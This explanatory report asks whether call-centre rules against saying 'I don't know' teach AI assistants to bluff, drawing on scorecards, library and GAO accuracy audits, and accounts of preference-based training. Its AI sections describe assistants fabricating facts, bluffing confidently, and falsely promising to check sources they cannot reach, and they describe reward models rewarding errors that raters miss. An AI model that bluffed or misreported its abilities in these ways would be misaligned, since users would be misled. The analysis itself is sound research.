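# Do call-centre norms against admitting ignorance teach AI assistants to bluff?

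## The hypothesis, and how service workers and AI assistants are trained

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which produces text by predicting, word by word, what is likely to come next. Assistants sometimes invent facts and state them with complete confidence. One proposed explanation is that call centres discourage staff from saying "I don't know", staff guess confidently instead, and AI assistants have acquired the same habit, partly by imitating service talk and partly from human ratings that resemble customer-satisfaction scores. No published study appears to trace the habit all the way from a workplace rule to a model's reply, so each step has to be judged separately.

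### One refund question, six replies

A shopper asks customer service whether she can get a refund on headphones she bought in a sale and has opened. The shop gives store credit for opened sale goods returned within fourteen days, but the person or AI assistant answering her does not know that rule. These are the replies she might get, with the correct answer for comparison.

| Reply | What the shopper hears | What lies behind it |
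|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "Store credit, if you return them within fourteen days." | The current rule |
| Sincere error | "Yes, a full refund within thirty days." | Last year's policy page, which the speaker had good reason to trust |
| Bluff | "Yes, a full refund within thirty days." | A guess that sounds right |
| Abstention | "I don't know." | Awareness of the gap |
| Finding out | "Let me find out." | A search that actually follows |
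| Escalation | "I'll put you through to the returns team." | Someone better able to answer |

A *bluff* is an answer stated as known by a speaker who lacks good grounds for it. A worker who relies on last year's policy page, with no reason to think it out of date, has good grounds and makes a sincere error if the policy has changed. The shopper cannot tell this error from a bluff, because she hears the same words either way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the word in nearly this sense when they compare language models to students who bluff in written exams by handing in plausible answers they hardly believe. A bluff can also be correct, as it would have been if the worker had guessed "store credit, fourteen days".

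*Fabrication* means presenting invented content, such as a policy, a source or a system fault, as fact, whatever produced it. The term matters most with machines, because one can ask a human worker afterwards what she knew. Anyone who checks the shop's policy can see that the thirty-day refund does not exist, which is enough to show that the AI assistant fabricated it. Showing that the assistant bluffed, by answering as if it had grounds when it had none, takes further evidence, for instance that asking the same question ten times produces several different rules.

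*Abstention* means declining to answer because one does not know. Researchers often define it more broadly. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, counts any refusal by a model to answer, which can include refusals for safety reasons. The grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built around unanswerable questions, are closer to the everyday sense. They include "I don't know" and "I am not sure" among their examples and exclude direct answers without caveats.

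An "I don't know" can itself be false. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses an assistant told to keep its operator's instructions confidential. It would be lying if it claimed not to know them, but it could honestly say "I can't say". Likewise, a worker who knows that a shopper is owed money, but claims not to know in order to save the shop the expense, is lying rather than abstaining.

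"Let me find out" is honest only if a search follows. An assistant that promises to check the shop's policy files when it has no access to them makes a false claim about what it can do. *Escalation*, also called handing over or referral, means passing the question to a person or system better able to answer it, such as a returns specialist, a supervisor or, if an AI assistant took the question first, a human agent.

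### How a call centre works

A call centre handles a company's customer enquiries in one operation, where each worker has a headset or a chat window and access to a central database. In *Styling the worker*, Cameron (2000) studied seven such centres in Britain, from directory enquiries to motor insurance. Callers wait in a queue. In many centres, software connects each caller to an operator as soon as one is free, so at busy times operators have only seconds between calls. Some systems also sort callers by subject to match them with an operator with the right training.

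Employers control how operators speak to differing degrees. A *script* prescribes wording or a sequence of steps. At Cameron's directory-enquiries centre, operators asked for the name, then the town, then the address, because the search software needed those three answers. They had 32 seconds for a standard enquiry, while the target at a rail-booking centre was four minutes. A *style rule* governs how the operator sounds, so an operator can follow it while giving the wrong refund policy. Operators should smile, even though callers can't see them, and must never sound bored. Assessors at one credit-authorisation centre listened for the depth of an operator's pitch, on the theory that pitch conveys sincerity and confidence.

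Supervisors can listen in on a call without the operator's knowledge, and some centres record every call for later review. Companies also hire mystery callers, who pose as customers and mark the operator's performance. Some of the workers Cameron interviewed said in practice they put the supervisor's requirements ahead of the caller's, because the supervisor's judgement had more immediate consequences for them.

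Managers combine their measures in a *scorecard*, a weighted list by which they evaluate each worker. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, name three measures that are standard in the industry:

- *handle time*, the time a worker spends on one contact, including holds and follow-up work;
- resolution rate, the share of contacts in which the worker solves the problem;
- a *satisfaction score*, which at the software company they studied was the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who would not.

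Managers at that company met each agent once a week for feedback. Bonuses, which usually depended on chats per hour and resolution rate, came to an estimated 20 to 40 percent of take-home pay.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform, handles the approximately 400,000 requests for after-sales chats it receives each day, including questions about refunds. A chatbot responds first, using the customer's order history and a fixed set of possible solutions. If it fails, the customer can move to a human agent, who typically handles two or three chats at once and has a searchable library of ready replies and procedures. Some solutions need approval from the seller or a back-end system.

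When a chat ends, Taobao asks the customer to rate it from one to five, and about 15 percent of chats get a rating. A shopper who is promised a full refund on headphones gives her rating before she has sent them back, so she can't yet tell whether the promise is true. Alibaba also counts how many customers contact it again about the same problem within three days, which can catch some of what the ratings miss.

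Companies commonly keep a second line of specialists and supervisors for questions that the first line of agents cannot settle. Reaching them takes time, and any time the agent spends on hold for them counts towards handle time.

### How an assistant is made

In *pretraining*, the first stage, developers run a huge amount of text through the model, including books, news articles, code and web forums, and adjust it until it predicts well what comes next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, calls the result a base model and describes it as generally unsuited to practical use as it stands. The model has still learned a lot, because, as Marks and colleagues point out, good prediction takes factual knowledge, some logic, and a sense of how people of many kinds talk. But it learns what is true only through what people wrote, so a false refund rule that hundreds of shoppers repeat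 online can be a better prediction than a true one that appears once.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the term post-training for everything that comes afterwards. It usually begins with *imitation training*, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model example conversations and train it to reproduce the replies. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to these methods, this stage teaches a model to give answers in the right form. Training on a true example makes the model more likely to give that true answer, but the example doesn't show whether its writer looked up the refund rule or made it up.

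*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers, puts judgements of quality next in the order of training. People compare replies to the same request and say which is better, a judgement called a *preference rating*. Raters can favour the truth if they know the facts or check them. Otherwise they can judge only by how the answer looks.

Developers use thousands of these comparisons to train a separate network, the *reward model*, to predict which reply people would prefer. Training depends on the difference between the two replies' scores, and the reply that people chose should score higher. The reward model learns from the raters' verdicts and not from the shop's policy, so it treats an error that raters missed as a good answer, and any bias the raters have can affect its scores.

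In the *reinforcement learning* that follows, the assistant produces replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely, within limits meant to preserve the model's command of language. Whether a reply is true affects this training only through its score.

Training methods vary. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. *What Broke & Why* reports that when a program can check the results, as with many mathematics and coding problems, developers often skip preference ratings and reward the verified result. This ties training much more closely to the truth, but few shoppers' questions have answers that a program can check.

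According to the same guide, reinforcement learning only reshapes attempts that a model already makes. If a model never tries "I don't know" during training, no reward for that answer, however large, will have any effect.

### The hypothesis in four links

The call-centre explanation makes four claims:

1. Services penalise staff who admit that they do not know.
2. Staff bluff as a result.
3. Service talk, or the norms behind it, reaches the data on which developers train models.
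4. Imitation training and preference ratings carry the habit into the model.

The full hypothesis is true only if all four claims are true. If each claim had a 70 percent chance of being true, and the claims were independent, the full hypothesis would have about a 24 percent chance.

The best evidence of a penalty would be documents, such as rules that forbid saying "I don't know", checklists that deduct marks for it, or pay schemes under which a transfer or a long hold costs the worker more than a wrong answer. A manual that bans a bare "I don't know" but tells staff to say "let me find out" bans only a phrase, and doesn't push staff to bluff if they have the time and means to find out. Scorecards that deduct more for wrong answers than for escalations would count directly against the claim.

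It is harder to show that staff bluff because of the penalty. Mystery callers who know the right answers can count the wrong ones, but their count includes sincere errors as well as bluffs. To separate the two, a researcher needs the worker's own account or a record of what was on the screen. Showing that the penalty causes the bluffing also requires a comparison, such as between similar centres with and without it, or of one centre before and after a rule change. Even if the penalties were well documented, the explanation would fail if wrong answers were just as common where staff may freely admit ignorance, or if most of them came from outdated reference pages.

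A model could learn how service workers talk from transcripts in its training data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a tool trained on chats between customers and support agents, with labels for outcomes such as resolution and handling time. That tool was built only to suggest replies to support staff. To find out whether a general assistant was trained on such chats, one would want a developer's account of its data or a public training set that includes them.

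The norm could also reach AI assistants without any transcripts, through customer-service manuals and advice on the web, or through the instructions developers give to people who write example replies. This claim would be weaker if service material made up a negligible share of the training data, or if the agents in it regularly said they would have to check.

A researcher could test the claim about imitation by training two copies of one base model on service chats that differ only in how the agent handles not knowing an answer, then comparing how often each copy fabricates, both about refunds and about unrelated subjects. Marks and colleagues give a reason to expect some effect on unrelated subjects. They think training on a reply shifts the model's *persona*, the character that its replies imply, towards someone who would give that reply, though they are unsure how complete this account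 is. If the two copies fabricated equally often, or if models with no service talk in their training fabricated just as much, imitation of service workers would explain little of the fabrication.

Ratings could teach an AI assistant to bluff without any influence from call centres. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to an honest "I don't know", the model will drift towards bluffing even if its training data never contained a service transcript. AI developers and call centres would then have made the same mistake independently. The habit would be inherited only if something linked the two, such as rating guidelines that developers had borrowed from customer-service practice.

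A company can also give an assistant this norm without training, by writing it into the instructions the assistant receives before each conversation. In the ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling real estate assistant raises issues of consent, trust and transparency*, Professor Burgess compares call-centre workers ordered to stick to the script with AI voice agents instructed to stay in role. Bluffing under such instructions is poor evidence of what the model learned in training, so a fair test has to hold the instructions constant.

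## How call-centre rules and scorecards make "I don't know" costly

At an insurance company's call centre in Glasgow, saying "I'm not sure" could lose an agent marks. *Linguistic Regulation and Interactional Reality* (Hultgren, 2008), which calls the company Thistle, describes the sheet its coaches use to score recorded calls. Agents earn marks for "positive language", and the sheet lists three negative statements to avoid: "that will be difficult", "that's not possible" and "I'm not sure". Coaches also score "ownership", for which they look for phrases such as "I'll be able to answer your query".

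Under these rules, an agent who doesn't know the answer gains marks for promising one and loses marks for saying she is unsure. Each month a coach scores five to ten of her calls, chosen at random and without warning, and the scores affect her end-of-year bonus and her chances of a pay rise.

But Thistle's coaches also deducted marks for wrong information, and agents who didn't know an answer had honest options. They could search electronic help files, hold up a coloured card to ask for a supervisor's support during a call, or transfer the caller to a colleague who knew more. So Thistle penalised the words "I'm not sure" without requiring anyone to guess. The main obstacle to finding an answer was time. Thistle's target for a call was three minutes and 45 seconds, and a hold of two minutes, the longest allowed, would use more than half of that.

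### Rules about how to sound

Thistle's sheet belongs to a wider practice of managing how service workers talk. Some of the centres Cameron describes gave operators a prompt sheet listing the moves to make and their order, or only a rough outline of the stages of a call, instead of a full script. Style rules applied with or without a script, because wording alone doesn't determine tone of voice. The directory-enquiries manual, for example, told operators to sound as if they had been waiting all day for that call.

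The employers had mixed reasons. One centre told its operators that a new standard script would improve service, but told their supervisors in a memo that it hoped the script would shorten calls.

The checklist that linked a deep pitch to sincerity and confidence had twelve points. The others that Cameron quotes cover smiling, volume, pace and the small noises that show an operator is listening. None of these deducts marks for admitting ignorance, and an operator could in principle pass them all while saying "I don't know" in a warm, steady voice. The pressure to bluff is indirect, because operators can sound sure more easily when they give an answer than when they admit they don't have one. An assessor who is listening for confidence can't tell from it whether the answer is true.

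Hultgren found similar style rules in materials from call centres in Britain, Denmark, Hong Kong and the Philippines. All four centres told agents to show that they were listening, express empathy and avoid jargon. She traces this style to North America and thinks that management consultants, among others, helped to spread it. The shared rules were about friendliness. Her comparison does not cover admissions of ignorance, so the rule against "I'm not sure" is evidence about Thistle, not about call centres in general.

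### The worker's two audiences

Linguists have long observed that people adjust how they speak to suit their listener. Cameron points out that a call-centre worker has two audiences, the caller and the supervisor who may be listening in. Managers or outside consultants decide how operators should speak, and supervisors check whether they do.

The shopper with the opened headphones and the supervisor can want different things from the call. The shopper needs the correct refund rule, but the supervisor can score the call long before the shopper finds out whether the operator gave it. If the supervisor scores manner more closely than content, the operator can get a higher score for a smooth wrong answer than for hesitating honestly.

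Cameron interviewed only six operators, two supervisors and four managers, and many of them feared disciplinary action if their employers found out. The workers' remarks show that some call-centre workers put the supervisor first, but not how many do. The workers were also describing their employers' demands in general, not what they did when they lacked an answer.

Written rules may have little effect on real calls. The centres Cameron visited would not let her use recordings, but her own observations and those of other researchers suggested that operators followed style rules unevenly. They followed the rules more closely when they assumed someone was monitoring them, which was usually a safe assumption.

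Hultgren obtained 79 calls from Thistle and 108 from a Danish mobile phone company she calls Mermaid. Thistle's agents used the prescribed greeting in 52 percent of the calls where it applied, and Mermaid's agents never used theirs word for word. Her counts leave out every rule that told agents to avoid a phrase, because she could not count something that wasn't there. So they can't show how often Thistle's agents held back an "I'm not sure", or what they said instead.

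The counts do suggest how agents cope when an employer demands both warmth and speed. Thistle wanted its agents to use the caller's name at least twice and to make small talk. They did the first in 44 of 73 calls and the second in only five. Hultgren later studied politeness in a Scottish call centre. Her explanation, as summarised in OU News' *The language of call centres and why it can "offend the ears"*, is that using the customer's name is the quickest way to give an impression of personal care. A guess is likewise a quick way to give an impression of knowledge. The comparison is limited, because a caller loses nothing when an agent skips the small talk, and agents may feel very differently about giving false information.

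Managers at Thistle told Hultgren that customer satisfaction mattered more than the number of calls, but several agents described the opposite. One, who enjoyed chatting to customers, often got into trouble for long calls. After he deliberately shortened them for a month, he received a printout of his statistics with a handwritten note: "Massive reduction in handle time this month. Keep up the good work!"

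### Banning the phrase or banning the admission

Trade advice often appears to forbid admitting ignorance outright, but *Call Centre Etiquette*, an article on the trade website Call Centre Helper, rules out only the words "I don't know". It lists them among fifteen things never to say to a customer because they can destroy the customer's confidence in the agent. The article also says that nobody expects an agent to know everything, and it recommends telling the customer that this is "not something I know off the top of my head" and offering to find out.

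Other items on the list also let agents look for an answer. An agent should not say "I'm new here", but can say that she needs to consult a colleague. If a question belongs to another department, she should transfer the call. She can put callers on hold if she tells them why and for how long.

One item does discourage a form of escalation. Call Centre Helper advises agents not to offer a supervisor, partly because the supervisor won't appreciate it and partly because agents "should have the confidence to give a final answer" themselves. This advice is meant for a stalemate with a customer, where the agent may know the answer. An agent who applied it to a question she couldn't answer would lose one honest way to respond.

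Not everyone in the trade accepts even the ban on saying "I don't know." Atkinson (2017), a senior writer at HDI, an organisation for technical-support staff, objected to a blog post that told agents to replace the phrase with "I'm sorry; I do not have that information," which he thought sounded scripted. He considers "I don't know" perfectly acceptable if the agent immediately promises to find out. He says the agent should also estimate how long that will take and meet or beat the estimate. For example, an agent who promises to call back within fifteen minutes should call within twelve, even if only with an update.

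The blogger's preferred sentence is an admission of ignorance, as Atkinson's is, but it is less useful because it includes no promise. Neither writer tells agents to make up an answer, so forbidden-phrase lists are weak evidence that services push staff to bluff. The lists are also only advice, and a centre that displays one may never deduct marks for breaking it.

Whether the agent can keep a promise to find out matters more. In one of Hultgren's Danish calls, the agent had no way to find out. A customer's phone had gone dead while Mermaid was taking over his number from another network. The agent tried to reach the department responsible, but nobody there picked up, and a technician could only confirm that there was a backlog. She told the customer she could not say exactly when the phone would work. When he asked what he should do in the meantime, she replied, "I really don't know."

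He had already become hostile, and her honesty did not calm him. She didn't invent a time, though doing so might have ended the call sooner. She may also have risked less than an agent at Thistle, because Mermaid calculated scores and commissions for groups of agents rather than individuals. One call can't establish whether she did, but it shows that an agent under heavy pressure from a caller may still admit ignorance.

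### What the Canada Revenue Agency's scorecard rewards

How much an agent loses by taking time to find an answer depends on the weights in her scorecard. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) gives the exact weights the country's tax authority used to evaluate its phone agents, who numbered about 4,500 in March 2025.

| What the agency scored | Share of the agent's total score |
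|---|---|
| Average handle time | 22.5% |
| Adherence to schedule | 22.5% |
| Authentication (confirming the caller's identity) | 11.25% |
| Communication | 11.25% |
| Behaviour | 10% |
| Completeness and accuracy of response | 9% |
| Action and process | 6.75% |
| Policy and procedure | 6.75% |

Handle time counted two and a half times as much as a complete and accurate answer. Schedule adherence counted as much as handle time and included taking calls until one minute before a scheduled break.

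A hypothetical example shows how these weights could favour guessing. Two agents are each unsure of the answer on 20 percent of their calls. The first always guesses. In the worst case for her score, every guess is wrong and reviewers catch every one, so she loses 20 percent of the nine points for completeness and accuracy, or 1.8 points. The second always checks and finds the right answer, but her longer calls reduce her handle-time score by a tenth, or 2.25 points. The first agent finishes 0.45 points ahead, even though she misinformed one caller in five.

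A third agent says "I don't know" and ends the call. She saves time, but she loses 1.8 points if reviewers treat a missing answer like a wrong one.

| What the agent does when unsure | Points lost for accuracy | Points lost for handle time | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses, always wrong | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Guesses, right half the time | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Says "I don't know" and stops | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
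| Checks and answers correctly | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

On these assumptions, a bare "I don't know" never scores better than a guess, and it scores worse whenever the guess might be right. A student faces the same choice in an exam that gives no marks for a blank answer and no penalty for a wrong one.

The comparison between guessing and checking is less certain, because it depends on the assumed loss of a tenth. The auditors' test calls allow a rough alternative estimate. In the 150 calls they made to the general enquiry lines, agents kept them on hold for an average of 4.6 minutes to search for information or transfer the call. If each check added 4.6 minutes to a call that would otherwise take 16.2 minutes, the agency's average handle time, checking on one call in five would lengthen the average call by about 6 percent. If the handle-time score fell by the same proportion, the agent would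 lose about 1.3 points. Checking would then lose the agent fewer points than guessing wrong every time, but still more than guessing right half the time.

The published weights don't come with marking rules, and those rules could change the result in either direction. If the agency scored handle time against a target, an agent well within it could check without losing points. If reviewers also deducted marks for a wrong answer under "policy and procedure", the most a guesser could lose would rise to 3.15 points, and checking would be the better choice.

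### How often a wrong answer costs the agent anything

The agency reviewed about 132,000 of the roughly 10.4 million calls that agents answered in the year to March 2025, or about one in 79. This low rate doesn't by itself reduce the penalty an agent can expect for guessing. If reviewers choose calls at random and score the agent on that sample, an agent who gives wrong answers on 20 percent of her calls can expect the same percentage among her reviewed calls, so her expected loss is still 1.8 points.

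Because the agency reviews few calls, an agent's score depends partly on luck. Until July 2025 it reviewed eight calls per agent each month, then cut the number to five. An agent who guesses on a fifth of her calls has about a 17 percent chance that a random sample of eight includes none of her guesses. With a sample of five, the chance is about 33 percent. In an unlucky month, two wrong answers among the five would lower her score by 3.6 points.

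Errors that reviewers miss, however, do lower the expected loss. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada re-examined 51 of the agency's reviews. For business taxes, the agency had rated all the calls in the sample accurate and complete, but the auditors found only 90 percent accurate and 50 percent complete. For individual taxes, the agency had rated 87 percent accurate and complete, while the auditors found 84 percent accurate and 74 percent complete. One reviewer had passed a call after assessing only one answer, and the agent's other answers were wrong. The samples are small, but they suggest that reviewers missed incomplete answers more often than false ones.

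Canada's scorecard is better evidence of a penalty for admitting ignorance than any list of forbidden phrases, because it shows how little the employer's evaluation depended on giving a right answer. It does not show that agents considered how they were scored and decided to bluff. They gave accurate answers to only 17 percent of the auditors' general questions about individual taxes, but nobody recorded whether they knew they were guessing. Poor feedback could explain many of the errors. Coaching, feedback and training after reviews came to less than half an hour per agent per year, so an agent could have repeated a sincere mistake for months.

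Some of the auditors' findings suggest that agents generally did not guess to save time. Agents kept the auditors on hold for 27 percent of the time after picking up, which means they often stopped to search or pass the question on. The agency's answered calls also grew longer, from about ten minutes in 2019–20 to sixteen in 2024–25.

The agency accepted the auditors' criticism and promised to finish reviewing its evaluation system by September 2026, with more emphasis on accuracy and completeness. In the worked example, moving just 1.5 points from handle time to accuracy would make guessing and checking score equally if every guess is wrong and reviewers catch them all. If half the guesses are right, it would take 6.75 points.

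## How often frontline staff give wrong answers instead of admitting ignorance

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada made 167 test calls to the Canada Revenue Agency between February and May 2025, asking up to five general questions on each. Agents answered accurately 17 percent of the time on individual taxes, 54 percent on business taxes and 56 percent on benefits. The office published no separate count of agents who said they didn't know, so the failures could include both wrong answers and admissions of ignorance.

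Real callers seem to have gotten accurate answers more often. The auditors also checked 153 recorded calls, 51 in each area. When callers asked about their own accounts, agents were accurate 93 percent of the time on individual taxes, 98 percent on benefits and 71 percent on business taxes. For general questions, the figures were 50, 89 and 80 percent. Only about a fifth of the agency's calls are general, so those three figures are probably based on about ten calls each. Still, the test callers asked only general questions, which most real callers don't ask and which agents answered less accurately on individual taxes.

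Finding out whether staff give wrong answers instead of admitting ignorance requires counting both. Two researchers did this in American libraries in the 1980s.

### Wrong data and "don't know" at the library desk

For a study published in 1986, Peter Hernon and Charles McClure trained graduate students to pose as library users and sent them to 26 public and academic libraries that held US government documents. At each library the students asked 15 prepared questions that staff could in principle answer from the library's own documents. Staff answered 241 of the 390 questions correctly, or 62 percent (reviewed in Tewell, 2010, *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected*).

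The remaining 149 questions matter most here. Whitlatch, in *Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services*, gives the exact counts.

| What the librarian did | Questions | Share of failures | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave wrong data | 96 | 64% | 25% |
| Said "don't know" and made no referral | 30 | 20% | 8% |
| Wrongly said the library didn't own a source | 23 | 15% | 6% |

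Librarians gave wrong data about three times as often as they said they didn't know and offered no further help. Including false claims about what the library owned, false statements outnumbered these admissions by four to one. Librarians also made referrals in 17 percent of all interactions, or about 66. But the correct answers and the three kinds of failure already account for all 390 interactions, so the referrals must overlap with them, and one can't simply add them to the admissions.

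This test shows more clearly than any other test of frontline staff that wrong answers can be more common than admissions of ignorance. It is much weaker evidence of bluffing, because it counts sincere errors among the 96 wrong answers and lucky guesses among the 241 correct ones.

The study also complicates the call-centre explanation, because its subjects were librarians at reference desks, not phone agents with handle-time targets. Unless their employers penalised "I don't know" in some other way, which Hernon and McClure did not test, staff can show this pattern without call-centre performance targets.

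### The "55 percent rule" and its critics

Hernon and McClure combined their result with those of earlier tests and proposed a "55 percent rule": librarians correctly answer about 55 percent of the factual and bibliographic questions they receive. Many librarians objected, and one critic, Andrew Hubbertz, argued that the figure resulted largely from how researchers chose their questions. As Agosto and Anderton summarise his argument in *Whatever happened to "Always Cite the Source?"*, researchers commonly drop questions that nearly everyone or nearly nobody gets right, so the average on the remaining questions has to fall in the middle.

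The test questions were also unlike most of what people ask. Whitlatch studied 257 real enquiries at five academic libraries in California. Only 11 percent asked for a specific fact and 18 percent for a particular citation. The rest were requests for material on a subject or help using the library's sources. Hernon and McClure regarded factual questions as relatively easy, but the librarians in Whitlatch's study rated them as less routine than the other enquiries.

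Tests with real questions have produced much higher scores. *Peer review of chat reference transcripts* (Pomerantz, Luo and McClure, 2006) reports that Matthew Saxton and John Richardson took a random sample of questions people had asked at reference desks and found that librarians answered over 90 percent accurately. *Not Dead Yet!* (Radford and Connaway, 2013) looked at simple factual questions that users asked librarians by online chat. The share answered correctly, completely and with a source rose from 78 percent in 2004–2006 to 90 percent in 2010.

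These criticisms concern how often librarians fail. A more important objection for bluffing is that two other library tests had about the same share of correct answers as Hernon and McClure's but far fewer wrong ones. In one, Beth Paskoff phoned 51 health-science libraries with six factual questions. In the other, researchers put the same 40 questions to 60 public library outlets in Maryland. Dudak's *The Myth of Half Right Reference* reprints the second test's full results.

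| Share of all questions | Government-document libraries (1986) | Maryland public libraries (1985) | Health-science libraries (1991) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 62% | 55% | 63% |
| Wrong answer | 25% | 6% | 4% |
| No answer and no referral | 8% | 5% | 8% |
| Referral elsewhere instead of an answer | No separate count | 7% | 25% |
| Other | 6% | 27% | None |

Paskoff's librarians sent callers elsewhere seven times as often as they gave wrong answers. In the Maryland study, the "other" category covers partial answers, sources where the user could find the answer, and directions to another part of the library. The original researchers counted all of these as failures. Dudak counts most of them as successes, along with referrals to other organisations, which raises the share of correct responses to 81 percent. That is generous, since a person with a referral still has no answer, though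 she has not been given a false one.

Staff who answer about 60 percent of questions correctly may give false answers often or hardly ever. Hernon and McClure's three-to-one ratio describes how staff at 26 libraries handled questions about government documents, and applying it to frontline staff in general would be a mistake.

Agosto and Anderton came closer to hearing someone bluff. They phoned the 25 largest public library systems in the United States and Canada with five easy questions, such as the date of Valentine's Day, and got 117 correct answers out of 125. Some staff sounded unsure but answered without checking. One gave the name of the state governor as if it were a question. Another, who had looked up the French for "chiropractor" and given the word for "aromatherapy", asked the caller, "Does this sound right?" Neither answer fully fits the definition of a bluff, because the callers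 could hear the doubt. Training staff to sound confident would have removed that warning without improving the answers.

### How often call-centre staff said they didn't know

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran three large tests of phone lines that answer questions about Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. *Medicare Part D* (2006) is the most useful because it reports how many times staff said they did not know or could not answer. GAO's callers posed as relatives of people choosing a prescription drug plan. They reached staff at ten large insurers 864 times and asked one of five questions on each call.

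Staff gave accurate and complete answers in 34 percent of the calls and incomplete ones in 29 percent. They said they didn't know or couldn't answer in 15 percent, which leaves about 22 percent with wrong answers. That is roughly three wrong answers for every two calls in which staff gave no answer, a much more even ratio than in the libraries Hernon and McClure studied.

One question GAO's callers asked was whether a low-income woman could join one of the insurer's plans without paying a premium. Staff gave no answer in 35 percent of these calls and a wrong answer in 31 percent. In more than 80 percent of the calls without an answer, staff suggested another place to ask, usually Medicare or the Social Security Administration.

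Staff were also more likely to give no answer when the question was harder. When asked which plan would be cheapest for someone taking three drugs, 8 percent gave no answer, compared with 30 percent for someone taking eight drugs. If call centres had strongly discouraged staff from saying "I don't know", one would expect them to guess in these cases, but many did not.

The 15 percent only roughly measures how often staff admitted they didn't know. Some staff at three centres said company policy forbade them to name the cheapest plan, which is a refusal rather than an admission of ignorance. GAO counted an answer as incomplete if the agent named the cheapest plan but said she couldn't work out its annual cost, so some honest admissions are in that category instead.

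Other agents gave a cost but got it wrong. For the patient taking eight drugs, 23 agents named the right plan but misstated its price. Almost all of these quotes were too low, 11 of them by more than $1,000. GAO's callers found staff polite, professional and easy to understand in 98 percent of calls, so they could hardly have told from an agent's manner which prices to doubt.

The agency that runs Medicare objected to the test, partly because the agency did not require insurers' staff to provide annual costs. GAO replied that agency officials had said staff should be able to answer the test's questions. It also pointed out that staff at the best centre had answered the three-drug question correctly 88 percent of the time.

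At each of the ten insurers, some agents answered the low-income question correctly, some answered it wrongly, and others said they didn't know or couldn't answer. Agents at the same centre presumably work under much the same rules, so the rules alone can't explain why some give a wrong answer and others give none.

### Refusals and evasions among the wrong answers

In July 2004, GAO made 420 test calls to 1-800-MEDICARE, the national help line for the public. Staff gave accurate answers in 61 percent of the calls and inaccurate answers in 29 percent, and the other 10 percent ended without an answer (GAO, *Medicare*, 2004).

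None of the 42 calls in that 10 percent involved an agent admitting ignorance. Twenty-one went to other help lines that had closed for the day, 16 dropped, four failed because an online tool was down for maintenance, and one went to a wrong number.

GAO counted some refusals as inaccurate answers. One question was whether a man should enrol in part of Medicare while his wife's employer still insured him. In 20 of the 70 calls about this, agents said that enrolment was a personal decision and that they couldn't answer. GAO marked these responses as inaccurate because the agents had a script with the answer. If these refusals aren't counted as wrong answers, the share of wrong answers on the help line falls from 29 percent to 24 percent.

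Another GAO report titled *Medicare* (2004), on call centres for doctors and other care providers, has the worst results of all. GAO asked 34 centres four questions about billing rules, each question 75 times. Only 12 of the 300 answers, or 4 percent, were correct and complete. Another 42 percent were partly correct or incomplete, and 54 percent were wrong. Results were almost as bad in a smaller test two years earlier, when 85 percent of 61 answers were wrong or incomplete.

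About 15 percent of the 300 answers were vague. Agents said, for example, that Medicare pays only for services that are medically necessary, or that it cannot approve payment in advance. GAO accepted that such statements might be true, but they didn't address the question. An agent who answers this way has neither bluffed nor admitted ignorance. If staff are under pressure not to say "I don't know", some may therefore evade the question instead, and a count of false answers would miss this.

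These agents did have an honest alternative. If they couldn't find an answer, they could consult a specialist and contact the caller later.

### Why a wrong answer may be sincere

GAO attributed the errors on the providers' lines to scattered information, confusing policies and high staff turnover. Agents had to search several electronic systems as well as paper manuals and bulletins, and Medicare's policies changed about 200 times a year. As many as 23 percent of agents left each year, compared with about 10 percent on Medicare's help line for the public.

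One of the billing questions, about treatment by students training as therapists, shows how an agent could give a wrong answer in good faith rather than bluff. During the test calls, agents referred GAO to 13 sources. Twelve were wrong or lacked part of the answer. The thirteenth contained GAO's exact question, but the answer beneath it was incomplete, and the rest was elsewhere in the document. GAO concluded that an agent could plausibly read the entry, give the wrong answer and assume it was correct and complete.

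Agents who share a misleading source should tend to make the same mistake, whereas invented answers are more likely to vary. GAO called 1-800-MEDICARE and asked whether a woman with three specified kinds of income qualified for a $600 credit towards her prescriptions. She did, but 55 of 70 agents got it wrong, generally because they looked at her total income and ignored a rule that some of it didn't count. Agents who guessed between yes and no should have been right about half the time. These agents were right in only 14 calls, so most of them were probably following the same incomplete version of the rule.

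The providers' lines produced one set of errors that looks more like guessing. GAO asked when Medicare would pay in full for a second operation on the same day. The correct answer included billing code 22, but in eight calls agents gave one of five other codes. Different people can also misremember a rule in different ways, however. Across the two questions that called for a code, agents gave one in only 16 of 150 answers, and nine of those codes were wrong. Agents inclined to invent specific details to satisfy callers would probably have given codes more often.

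GAO's list of causes doesn't rule out bluffing. GAO based it on the test answers, visits to two centres and interviews with officials, and did not follow up individual wrong answers with the agents who gave them. Better evidence was technically possible, because 14 of the 34 centres could record an agent's screen along with the call.

Training can reduce errors even if staff are no more willing to say "I don't know". After the US tax authority identified the topics its phone staff got wrong and trained them accordingly, accuracy on tax-law questions rose from 79 to 85 percent in a year. This suggests that lack of knowledge caused some of the errors, but it doesn't show whether staff had been bluffing, because an agent who has learned the answer no longer needs to guess.

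### When scripts help and when they mislead

Agents at 1-800-MEDICARE used scripts, which were written answers they could read to callers in whole or in part. An agent typed keywords from the caller's question, and the computer suggested scripts to choose from. Agents didn't need to know anything about Medicare when they were hired. They had about two weeks of classroom training, and the centre expected them to rely on the scripts instead of memory.

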